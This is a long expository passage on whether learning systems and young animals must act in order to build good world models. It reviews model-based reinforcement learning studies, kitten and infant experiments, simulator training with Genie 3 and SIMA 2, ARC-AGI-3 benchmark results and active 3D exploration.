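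Ross and Bagnell tried the alternating method on a simulated helicopter with four controls and a state of 21 numbers. To learn to hover, the learner collected 100 records per round for 50 rounds, or 100 rounds when the controls responded with a delay. The exploration data came from three sources: an expert controller, the same controller with random disturbances, and small random variations around the desired position. The alternating method learned to hover well with all three. Fitting a model to exploration data alone, even with the same number of records, worked with only one source in each condition, with or without the delay. The alternating method eventually hovered better than the expert controller.

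They also tested an earlier method that used expert data in the first round and only the learner's own flights afterwards. Its performance improved at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to too little exploration. So the learner needed its own data to correct its model in the states its plans reached, but it also continued to need data from elsewhere that covered other states.

The argument for a learner collecting its own data is strongest when its model is too simple to be right everywhere. The linear models in the helicopter tests, for example, couldn't fully represent the delayed controls. A limited model can be accurate only in some situations, and the learner's own behaviour shows where accuracy matters. This fits Sutton and Javed's "big world" argument. If the model could represent the system exactly, and the data it was given covered every situation and action well enough,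 the learner wouldn't need to collect its own.

### Staying close to the records

Offline learning trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot use Ross and Bagnell's remedy, which requires new data. The alternative is to penalize plans that rely on the model where it may be wrong. Ostrovski and colleagues list two such methods from 2020, MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) and MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues). MOPO reduces the predicted reward in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL ends a simulated run with a low score when the run enters a region that the data cover too poorly.

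A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models from different starting points and measure how much they disagree. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the models agree about the 990 sound plans but differ by 40 points about the other ten. Subtracting this difference from the predicted scores lowers those ten from 120 to 80, so the planner chooses the plan that is really worth 100.

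An uncertainty penalty can make the planner reject the best plan, because that plan may be one that few people have recorded. The penalty can compensate for sparse data, but it can't correct an error that all the models share, such as one caused by a confounder. The film of the wet road contains 1,000 hard stops, so every model trained on it would put the chance of sliding under hard braking close to 17%. Because their predictions would be nearly identical, the penalty would be tiny, and the planner would still choose to brake hard.

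### When a model treats its own action as evidence

Some systems use one network both to predict what happens and to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that can arise when such a network learns from an expert who has information the network lacks.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A network trained on records of the expert correctly learns that, in those records, whoever opens a box finds a prize. If the network then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half, but in the training data a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1.

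To avoid the mistake, the network has to treat its own action as an intervention. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence an informed expert's choice would have provided. The network can learn about the boxes from the result of its action, but not from having chosen that action.

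Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a network starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as though the expert had made it, the probability it assigns to machine 3 rises to 33%, despite the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. In simulations of 20 plays each, the network that treated its choices as the expert's settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. The network that treated them as interventions was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three.

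This problem is separate from coverage, because Ortega and colleagues point out that it remains even if the records contain every possible sequence of actions and results. Their solution requires the expert to be available during training. The network acts, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and the training error depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's action. DAgger, the imitation method that Ross and Bagnell adapted for world models, collects data in a similar way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that DAgger trains on the situations the learner's policy reaches, so that the policy learns the effects of its own interventions.

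Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2021 that learning the correct behaviour from demonstrations alone is an open problem when the expert's reasons are hidden. A learner would need assumptions about what the expert might have known. The problem does not arise if the records include everything that influenced the expert. That would explain why Lampinen and colleagues' network could learn to experiment by imitation, since its expert followed a fixed routine and knew only the results the network could also see. Bengio's design treats the Predictor's released answers as interventions, which avoids the same mistake in one important case.

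### Exploratory data for a learner that never acts

The passive twin learned from narrow data, generated by a player trying to score points. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) studied data from exploration instead. In their framework, ExORL, a program first moves a simulated body for a million steps without a task. The researchers then calculate the reward each step would have earned in a chosen task, and a separate learner trains on the labelled data without acting.

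One study compared nine ways of collecting data and five learning algorithms. One algorithm only imitated the recorded actions, and three had safeguards designed for offline learning, in which the data is fixed in advance. The fifth, TD3, was a standard algorithm with no safeguard against overestimating the value of actions. On exploratory data, TD3 usually beat the three with safeguards.

On a two-legged body called Walker, TD3 scored 106% higher on average with exploratory data than with data from a program that had been learning to stand. The average covers standing, walking, running and flipping. When a quarter of the data was exploratory and the rest came from the standing program, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as when all of it was exploratory.

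The benefit of exploration varied by task. With a simulated robot arm, random movements produced better data than any of the eight more deliberate methods, which drove the arm out of the area where it had to work. Results for a simulated running cheetah stayed well below the best known performance.

These learners trained value functions on fixed data they had not collected, yet they nearly mastered standing and walking. This is evidence against the broadest reading of Ostrovski and colleagues' conjecture, although controlling simulated bodies is a different problem from playing Atari games, and the conjecture concerns training that continues indefinitely. The difference between the two studies is consistent with the table row in which more random actions helped the passive twin, and with Beckmann and colleagues' 2026 comparison of random and efficient taxi routes.

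### Curiosity as a way to collect data

Something still has to collect broad data, and random movement rarely reaches situations that take skill to reach. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built a system called Plan2Explore that uses its world model to look for places where the model is poor. It trains five small networks to predict the next state and measures their disagreement about an action:

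D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. If five networks predict that a pushed block will move 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres, the disagreement D is 10. The system practises inside its world model to find actions that lead to high disagreement, carries them out, and adds the results to its data. Once the networks have been trained on enough pushes, their predictions converge and the system no longer favours pushing.

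An earlier form of curiosity rewarded a system for large prediction errors, so the system could keep seeking out random events indefinitely. Rewarding disagreement between networks avoids this problem. No network can predict the roll of a die, but after enough rolls all five will predict the average, 3.5, and D will approach zero. Sekar and colleagues show that D approximates the information gain from an action.

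The system was tested on 20 control tasks, using only camera images. After exploring without rewards, it received the task's reward function and learned a policy inside its model, with no further contact with the environment. Its performance came close to that of Dreamer, a similar system that had received the task's rewards throughout. In another test, it became competitive with Dreamer after 1,000 episodes of exploration and 100 to 150 episodes of practice.

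Dreamer collected all its own data while learning to make the cheetah run forward, and it learned that task well. But a policy trained in its model for running backward or for flipping in either direction did no better than one based on random exploration. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Oh describes reusing a model for new tasks as a main advantage of separating how the world works from what the system should do. Dreamer's failure on the other three tasks shows that a learner can act, correct its errors and still end up with a model useful only for the task it was pursuing.

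### Diamonds from recorded play

Silver and Sutton expect experience to overtake human data, and agents have learned to play Minecraft from each. Finding a diamond there requires a long series of tasks, such as making the right tools, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds without human data. Every copy the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps of its own play.

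Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, reached the same goal from a fixed dataset. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and never played the real game during training. It used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, OpenAI's earlier offline system. It chose sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions based on screen images. Hafner and colleagues say it was the first system to obtain diamonds purely from offline data, which is a lower standard than obtaining them reliably.

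Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next frames of the game from the frames and actions so far. Where a recording has no action labels, a placeholder replaces the action. Hafner and colleagues report that the model needed only a small amount of labelled video to learn what actions do and could get most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. The system then learns to predict the recorded players' actions and the rewards for each task. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on play that the world model generates.

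In this last stage, the policy could easily learn to exploit errors in the model. To keep the policy close to the data, Dreamer 4 starts every imagined run from a moment in the recordings and penalises the policy for departing too far from the players' recorded behaviour. Dreamer 4 also trains a value function, but on imagined play that follows its current policy. When the policy tries an action whose value is overestimated, the world model can predict a worse result, which corrects the estimate. This correction depends on the model's accuracy, and Dreamer 4 has no access to the real game to correct the model.

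Another feature guards against a mistake like the one with the prize and the frog. The part of the network that predicts the game doesn't receive the policy's task as input. If it did, it might learn that people looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict a diamond regardless of the policy's actions. Hafner and colleagues call this separation crucial, because only actions should directly influence the predicted future.

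Dreamer 4 is strong evidence that a learner can get an adequate world model for a complex task from other people's actions. A video game is a favourable case, though, because its rules stay the same and thousands of hours of recordings can cover much of what a player needs. None of the experiments shows how much worse a world model, as opposed to a value function, is when its learner only watches. To find out, researchers could repeat the twin experiment with two world models. A planner would act using one model, and both would train on the resulting data. Each would then guide a planner in a separate test. Both models would have the same coverage and neither would have learned a value function, so a consistent advantage for the model used to collect the data would have to come from the correction of its own errors.

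## Self-produced movement in young animals and infants

Ostrovski and colleagues' passive network learned from the experience its twin's actions produced. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with the same structure, using kittens. Supporters of theories that tie perception to movement, such as O'Regan and Noë's, often cite the experiment.

The conclusion to draw from the kitten experiment depends on what the kittens failed to learn. A young animal has to learn to guide its movements by sight, for example by putting out a paw at the right moment, and this knowledge depends on its own body. It also has to know how objects behave, for example that a ball behind a screen still exists, which is true for any observer.

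### Kittens in a carousel

Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For three hours a day they put each pair in a lit drum with patterned walls. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. The other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw the walls go by in much the same way, but only the first kitten caused the motion.

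The researchers then gave the kittens three tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws in time. They moved an object quickly towards the kitten's face to see whether it would blink. They put each kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. All the active kittens stretched out their paws and blinked, and they stepped down on the shallow side of the cliff in all 12 trials. The passive kittens failed the first two tests and chose the two sides of the cliff about equally often.

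The passive kittens could follow a moving object with their eyes, so they were not blind. They also passed the tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room. They had lacked a connection between what they saw and how to move, which the free movement supplied.

In a later experiment, Hein and his colleagues let kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. When using the first eye, the kittens stretched out their paws and avoided the drop. When using the other eye, the same kittens did neither, so weak legs or a general fear of moving can't explain the result.

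Other experiments showed that guiding movement by sight involves several skills. Kittens that had never seen their own forelegs could stretch them towards a surface but couldn't aim them. Hein later reported that kittens can't learn to guide their reaching by sight until they can guide their walking that way. He suggested that eye movements provide an innate link from which the other skills develop.

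### Whether movement or attention made the difference

Other researchers had difficulty repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk, who had helped invent the visual cliff, suspected that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention to their surroundings. In the 1980s, he tested this with Shepherd and Miller, using kittens that couldn't walk around during their hours in the light. Some watched toy cars race around a track, and others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid attention learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

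The kittens that watched the cars matter more, because they could not control what happened on the track. Their success is evidence that an animal can learn to recognise a drop without walking. But Walk's kittens could still move their eyes and heads, so they were not completely passive. Attention could also explain the experiment with separate eyes, since a bored kitten may not have looked at much while being carried.

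Research on adults took a similar course. Held had people wear prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around adapted to the shift, while those pushed in a wheelchair did not. But other laboratories found adaptation in people who moved passively or not at all. One explanation is that people who look at their hand through a prism can notice that it isn't where they feel it to be, no matter who moved it. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that self-produced movement helps people adapt but is not essential.

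### Crawling and fear of heights

Mothers report that babies who have just started to crawl will go over the edge of a bed if nobody stops them. Within two to four weeks, the babies begin to avoid edges. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) review their group's research into this change.

Babies can perceive depth before they start to avoid heights. When researchers lowered 6-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl onto a visual cliff, the babies put out their hands for the shallow side but not for the deep side, where they landed happily. Even 1-month-olds respond to an expanding pattern that seems about to hit them, as Johnson and Mason (2002) note. These babies had always been carried from place to place, yet they could do roughly what the passive kittens could not. Experience of falling doesn't explain why babies start to avoid heights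 either, because those who have fallen more are no more likely to do so.

Campos and his colleague Bennett Bertenthal proposed that crawling teaches babies a new way to keep their balance. As a baby crawls forward, the scene at the edges of its vision streams past, and it learns to use this flow to sense its own movement. At a drop, the nearest visible surface is far away and the flow almost stops, which makes the baby feel unsteady. To measure how much babies rely on the flow, researchers seat them in a "moving room" with sliding side walls and record how much they sway with the walls.

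Comparing babies who crawl with babies of the same age who don't could be confounded, since faster brain development could cause both earlier crawling and earlier fear. The researchers therefore randomly assigned babies who couldn't crawl either to drive a motorised cart with a joystick or to have no such training. The drivers swayed more with the walls. Their heart rates also differed more between the deep and shallow sides of the cliff, and this larger difference appeared only in babies who swayed more.

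This is good evidence that driving caused the change, but it doesn't show that the babies had to be the ones driving. The experiments compared drivers with babies who had no cart training. No group of babies rode as passengers, like the kitten in the gondola. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (2019) suggests that repeatedly seeing the scene flow past during movement might be enough, and that controlling the cart could help by directing the baby's attention. Some babies without cart training also swayed strongly with the walls and showed signs of wariness. Anderson and colleagues accept that moving around may not be necessary for these changes, although it is how most babies get the experiences that produce them.

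Babies who crawl also tend to be better at finding hidden objects. If a toy is hidden several times in one location and then in another, babies of 8 or 9 months often keep looking in the first location. In one study of 8.5-month-olds, 76% of those who had been crawling on hands and knees or using a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks looked in the right location after a three-second delay. Only 13% of those who couldn't move around on their own did.

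Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better at searching than babies who couldn't crawl, even though the belly crawlers also moved themselves. The researchers suggest that belly crawling takes so much effort that it leaves little attention for the surroundings. This fits Walk's view, which Anderson and colleagues quote, that the role of movement "seems to be mainly that of properly directing attention". Anderson and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that crawling causes the improvement in searching.

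In another experiment, researchers hid an object under one of two cups and then moved the baby to the opposite side of the table. Hands-and-knees crawlers found the object in 72% of trials, compared with 25% for babies who couldn't crawl. When the researchers turned the table instead, the two groups did equally well. The crawlers' advantage was in keeping track of places as they themselves moved, not in knowing more about hidden objects.

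### Sticky mittens

Three-month-olds can rarely grasp a toy, so in 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave them Velcro-covered mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens on contact. Babies who trained with them for ten minutes a day over two weeks then made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies.

A later study added a group whose parents moved the toys and touched them to the babies' hands. The share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% with sticky mittens and from 5% to 12% in the comparison group. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a review of the 17 studies that followed Needham's first, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) caution that the mittens group was already reaching more than twice as much as the comparison group before training. Several papers reused data from the same babies, so the number of papers overstates the independent evidence.

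It is also unclear whether the Velcro helps. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* (2016) describes an experiment comparing sticky mittens with ordinary ones. Both groups improved, but only the babies with ordinary mittens ended up doing significantly more reaching for the toy they were looking at than untrained babies did.

In a larger study, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) set out their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Klaus Libertus had run several of the earlier experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 96 Swedish 3-month-olds to three groups of 32. The table gives the total number of reaches in each group before and after the two weeks.

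| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Parents moved the toys | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

Reaching increased by about half in every group, and van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the mittens did not help. Families in the mittens group trained for an average of 90 minutes in total, less than the 140 minutes that ten minutes a day would give, so more training might have had an effect.

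There is better evidence that wearing the mittens helps babies understand other people's actions. In the usual test, a baby watches someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the baby loses interest. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. In one study, babies who had just spent 200 seconds with sticky mittens looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, which suggests they had seen the earlier reaches as aimed at a particular toy. Babies without this training did not look longer. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies with positive effects on social perception, although the effect may disappear when the test uses different toys from the training.

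A related experiment gives a reason to doubt that attention explains all such effects. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), babies who had practised using a cane as a tool then copied the goal of an adult's tool use. During the demonstration, they paid about as much attention to the goal, the adult and the other toy as babies who had not yet practised. This doesn't rule out a difference in what they noticed during practice.

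These experiments concern other people's actions. Few experiments have tested whether babies learn about objects by handling them. In one, 4.5-month-olds with sticky mittens learned to detect which of two colliding balls made the other move, while babies with ordinary mittens did not. The trained babies could not do this in new situations. Another experiment found that mitten training did not improve babies' ability to recognise rotated objects. But at 6 months, babies who had handled an object were better at this than babies who had only watched it.

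### What infants know about objects before they can crawl

Experiments that measure how long babies look at things suggest that they know a good deal about objects before they can move around. In one type, a baby sees a rod whose middle is hidden behind a block. If the two visible ends move together, 4-month-olds treat them as parts of one object. *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth* (Kellman, Spelke and Short, 1986) extended this finding from sideways movement to movement up and down and towards or away from the baby.

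A baby who is moving has a harder problem, because its own motion also shifts the image of the rod. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that an inexperienced baby couldn't tell the two kinds of motion apart. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) tested this by moving 4-month-olds in a chair while they watched the rod. The babies perceived a single object when the rod moved, but not when only their own motion shifted its image. They had never crawled, and the chair was moving them, yet they could tell an object's motion from their own.

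Whether babies know that hidden objects still exist is more controversial. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed 5-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then placed a box in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen swung all the way through the space the box should have occupied than when it stopped at the box. The researchers concluded that the babies knew the hidden box was still there.

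Later researchers found that babies also looked longer at the full swing when there was no box. They may have preferred the larger movement, or the one they had already seen many times, so longer looking doesn't have to mean that a baby is surprised by something impossible. The results are also puzzling because, in the search experiments, babies several months older look for a toy in the wrong place. Babies might know where an object is before they can use that knowledge to guide a search, or looking times might make them appear to know more than they do.

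None of these results shows that babies learned about objects by watching. Kellman and colleagues (1987) consider the evidence on how babies perceive whole objects consistent with unlearned mechanisms. If the mechanisms are unlearned, evolution supplied the knowledge, and a system that starts without it might still need to act to acquire it. LeCun's video models are a more direct test of what a system can learn about objects by watching alone.

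### Children who cannot move around

If children had to move around to learn about space, those with severe motor impairments should have lasting gaps in their spatial knowledge. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of seven babies with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine and spinal cord do not form properly, often delaying crawling. The babies began crawling between 8.5 and 13.5 months of age. Every month, researchers hid a toy in one of two places and tested whether the babies could find it. The babies searched correctly in 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. They started crawling at different ages, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to age alone. But the same developments in the nervous system might have improved both crawling and searching, and the monthly tests also gave the babies practice.

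Differences can persist into adulthood. In another study, nine young adults with spina bifida took longer than nine able-bodied people to learn routes they were driven along, and they noticed fewer landmarks. Those who could walk did better than those who used wheelchairs. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such results are difficult to interpret because the same brain damage may affect both movement and spatial ability.

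Children with spinal muscular atrophy allow a cleaner comparison because the disease weakens the muscles but generally spares the intellect. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) found that toddlers with the disease were about as good as healthy toddlers at searching for hidden objects. This counts against the claim that a child must crawl or walk to develop this ability. But these toddlers could still look around and use their hands to some extent, so the result doesn't show what a child could learn without acting at all.

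An experiment with 4- to 6-year-olds separated choosing a movement from carrying it out. The children got to know the positions of objects in a large room in one of four ways:

- walking around on their own;
- walking while an experimenter led them;
- riding in a wheelchair that an experimenter steered;
- riding in a wheelchair while telling the experimenter where to go.

The children who walked on their own and those who directed the wheelchair were best at finding the objects later. So the children benefited from choosing the movements, even when somebody else performed them.

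No study of this kind completely removes a child's movement. *The Integration of Body Movement and Attention in Young Infants* reports that in 1- and 3-month-olds, rapid changes in body movement come just before shifts of gaze. Even a baby who seems only to be watching is using its body, so attention and movement are hard to separate in very young children.

### Models trained on what a child saw

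A neural network can learn from a child's view without moving. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network to match still frames from a child's videos with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. The 61 hours of video came from a camera that the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the videos, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds, it was right 34.7% of the time.

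In 2025, Ke and colleagues found units in this network that responded to kinds of objects whose names were not in its training vocabulary, so it had learned some visual categories without being given their names. But a world model requires more than learning what things look like and what they are called. Because the network receives only single frames, it cannot learn how one frame leads to the next, or what would happen if someone pushed the ball.

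The network learns passively from the videos, but the child was active, turning to look at things, walking up to them and picking them up. Bambach, Crandall, Smith and Yu (2018), in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, measured how much such choices can matter. They put head cameras on toddlers and parents playing together with the same toys, then trained networks on each set of images. The networks trained on the toddlers' images recognised the toys better. Those images contained more large, clear views of the toys and a wider range of unusual views.

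A network can benefit from the toddlers' choices without making any of its own, just as the taxi network benefited from random routes it had not chosen. But the camera records only what the child saw, not the commands that moved the child's head and hands. A network trained on this video is like the kitten in the gondola, except that the kitten already had a body and recovered after two days of walking around in it. The network would have to be connected to a body before it could learn to guide one.

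## Acting only inside a simulator

A network that has learned only from video could practise in a simulator instead of with a real body. It would be acting in all four senses, but would change nothing outside the computer.

Practice in a simulator can turn known rules into skill, as AlphaGo's games against itself did, but it can't reveal facts about the real world that the simulator lacks. The simulator's output depends only on its program and random numbers, so running more trials can't supply the missing facts. A learner can pick up true facts that engineers built into the simulator, but somebody had to measure those facts first.

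### A robot trained with the wrong friction

Suppose a robot has to push a box so that it slides 50 centimetres and stops on a mark. A box released at speed v slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers set μ to 0.3 in the simulator, and the robot learns to release the box at 1.72 metres per second, which is right for that value. But on the real table μ is 0.2, so the box slides 75 centimetres. More simulated practice would make the robot more consistent, and the box would still overshoot by 25 centimetres.

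A common remedy, domain randomisation, draws a new value of μ for each simulated attempt, for example between 0.1 and 0.4. If the robot gets only one push per attempt, it can at best learn a compromise speed, because it can't tell what μ is. If it gets two, it can learn to use the first as a measurement. On the real table, a first push at 1.72 metres per second sends the box 75 centimetres, which implies that μ is 0.2. The robot then pushes another box at 1.40 metres per second, and it stops on the target. The robot still needed a real push to measure the friction, although it had learned in the simulator how to adjust for it.

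Randomising the friction doesn't correct for features the simulator leaves out. Suppose μ is really 0.25 and the table slopes by 5 centimetres per metre, while every simulated table is level. A first push downhill at 1.72 metres per second again sends the box 75 centimetres, so the robot infers that μ is 0.2. When it pushes uphill at 1.40 metres per second, the box stops after 33 centimetres. Engineers could randomise the slope as well, but they would first have to notice that real tables slope.

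### Practice in generated worlds

Engineers write many simulators by hand, but a world model can also serve as one. Genie 3, a successor to the Genie model that inferred its controls from unlabelled video, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move through it. It runs at 20 to 24 frames per second, according to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*. Because each frame builds on earlier ones, errors accumulate. Two of its developers, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory goes back about one minute. Google opened the model to some subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

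Google DeepMind wants to train agents in simulated worlds like those Genie 3 generates. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* quotes the company on "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), lead author Jack Parker-Holder hopes for a "Move 37 moment", a reference to a Go move that AlphaGo found and human players would not have expected.

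The comparison with Go is imperfect because AlphaGo's simulated games followed the exact rules, so a surprising move that worked in simulation also worked on a real board. A surprising manoeuvre in Genie 3 might work only because the model predicts its result wrongly. Generating more worlds would not necessarily expose the error, since the same model generates them all.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind trained in games and tested in Genie 3. It sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a model trained on text and images, and trained it further, mostly on recordings of people playing games, before adding reinforcement learning. Without the game training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the test tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. General knowledge was evidently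 not enough to control a game character. But this doesn't show that the models had to act to learn control, because most of the additional data recorded human players' actions.

SIMA 2 can also improve without new human recordings. One Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in SIMA 2's training data. At first SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after repeated practice it passed all of them. Because the same model scored both the practice and the final results, part of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. In a more independent test, people told the agent what to do next, and the practised version got much further through the game than the unpractised one, building a shelter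 within an hour.

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural landscapes from the same model. Its scores often rose by 25 points or more on the practised tasks, and also rose on most of the landscape tasks. Because Genie 3 generated both settings, this test can't expose an error that the model makes in both. The SIMA Team present robots as a possible later use, but all the reported results come from games, research simulators and generated worlds, so they don't measure how much of the skill would carry over to a real street.

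### Games with rules that nobody explains

Acting in a simulator reveals new facts when the learner has to understand the simulator itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of games that test this kind of learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

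The score depends on how many actions a solver needs on its first encounter with a game. For each level it completes, it earns

(human actions / solver's actions)²

up to a cap, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the solver takes 100, it earns 1%. The baseline comes from a roughly middle-ranking player among those who completed the level. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

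The table shows results on the semi-private games, which developers can't inspect. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game.

| Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up at the March 2026 release | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
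| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a similar jump in Sol's score to retained reasoning and compaction, which condenses a long history. Solvers that can take the same actions can therefore differ greatly in how much they retain from the results.

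Astra also explores efficiently. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though he didn't specify the harness.

A solver has to act in the private games to gather evidence about them, because it has no record of anyone else playing them. A record can replace some of that acting, as it does in the 25 public games, where a program released by the foundation scores 100% by replaying human moves, though it learns nothing about the rules.

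### What players say as they work out the rules

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked paid players to think aloud as they played the public games, and analysed 144 completed runs by 64 people. In one game, a player guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew the pattern and was right. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the player ran more tests and suspected that the character's size mattered.

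The researchers catalogued 354 rules across the games and recorded when each rule first took effect in a run and when the player first showed an understanding of it. They used a language model for much of this work and checked samples by hand. In only 4% of the 1,425 cases with both times did players recognise the rule before it took effect. They seldom worked out a rule just by looking at the screen, though they may not have voiced every guess. Seeing a rule in operation wasn't always enough either, since recognition came about 91 actions later on average, and 24 actions later for language models with harnesses.

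Players did most of their experimenting while trying to win. About 9% of their actions served only to gather information, 47% served only to pursue a goal, and 28% served both purposes. When gathering information, people explored without a definite hypothesis in 41% of actions, compared with 11% for the language models. Both groups tested a specific hypothesis in about 49% of these actions.

Because Liu and colleagues kept only completed runs, the figures don't show how often people succeed. The study also had no group that only watched. Like the kitten in the gondola, new participants could watch recordings of these runs without acting, and researchers could then test them on the rules.

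### The limit of a single view

A simpler reason that some questions require action is that the answer is out of sight. Li, Wang and Vasconcelos (2026) give a short proof of this in *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*. Their system, ACT3D, starts with one view of a scanned room and a question such as how many beds it contains. It can move a virtual camera up to 12 times before answering.

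Consider all the rooms that would look the same from the views seen so far. The question is answerable only if every one of these rooms gives the same answer. A model that has just the first view, o₀, and the question, q, can do no better on average than

E[ max P(y | q, o₀) ], taking the most probable answer y each time

Suppose a view from a doorway shows no bed, but 60% of rooms with that view have one behind the door. If a model has only this view, its best answer to "Is there a bed?" is yes, which will be right 60% of the time however capable the model is. A model that can turn the camera can find out. In principle it can never do worse, because it can still answer without turning the camera.

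This ceiling comes from views that are missing when the model answers, so it would apply even to a model with perfect general knowledge of rooms. It doesn't limit what a model can learn from recordings, which could teach it the 60% figure. Someone else could also supply the missing view, so the model doesn't have to move the camera itself.

The test results support this. Training raised the average accuracy of ACT3D's base model from 31.2% to 53.2% across six benchmarks. On one of them, the gain was 0.6 percentage points for questions that needed the least exploration and 16.3 for those that needed the most. But Ross3D, a passive model that receives many views in advance, beat ACT3D on two benchmarks, scoring 50.7% against at most 45.5% on one and 62.6% against 49.8% on the other. Being able to act is of limited use to a model that chooses its views badly. Another model, InternVL3.5-38B,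 averaged 47.6% with views chosen for it and 43.9% when it moved the camera itself.

### Whether confinement prevents agency

An agent can aim for outcomes in a game as well as in the physical world, so SIMA 2 can be an agent inside its games. Confining such a system to a simulator limits what it can affect but doesn't change how it chooses. Developers who hope to transfer these systems to robots rely on this, because they want the robot to pursue goals in the real world as it did in simulation.

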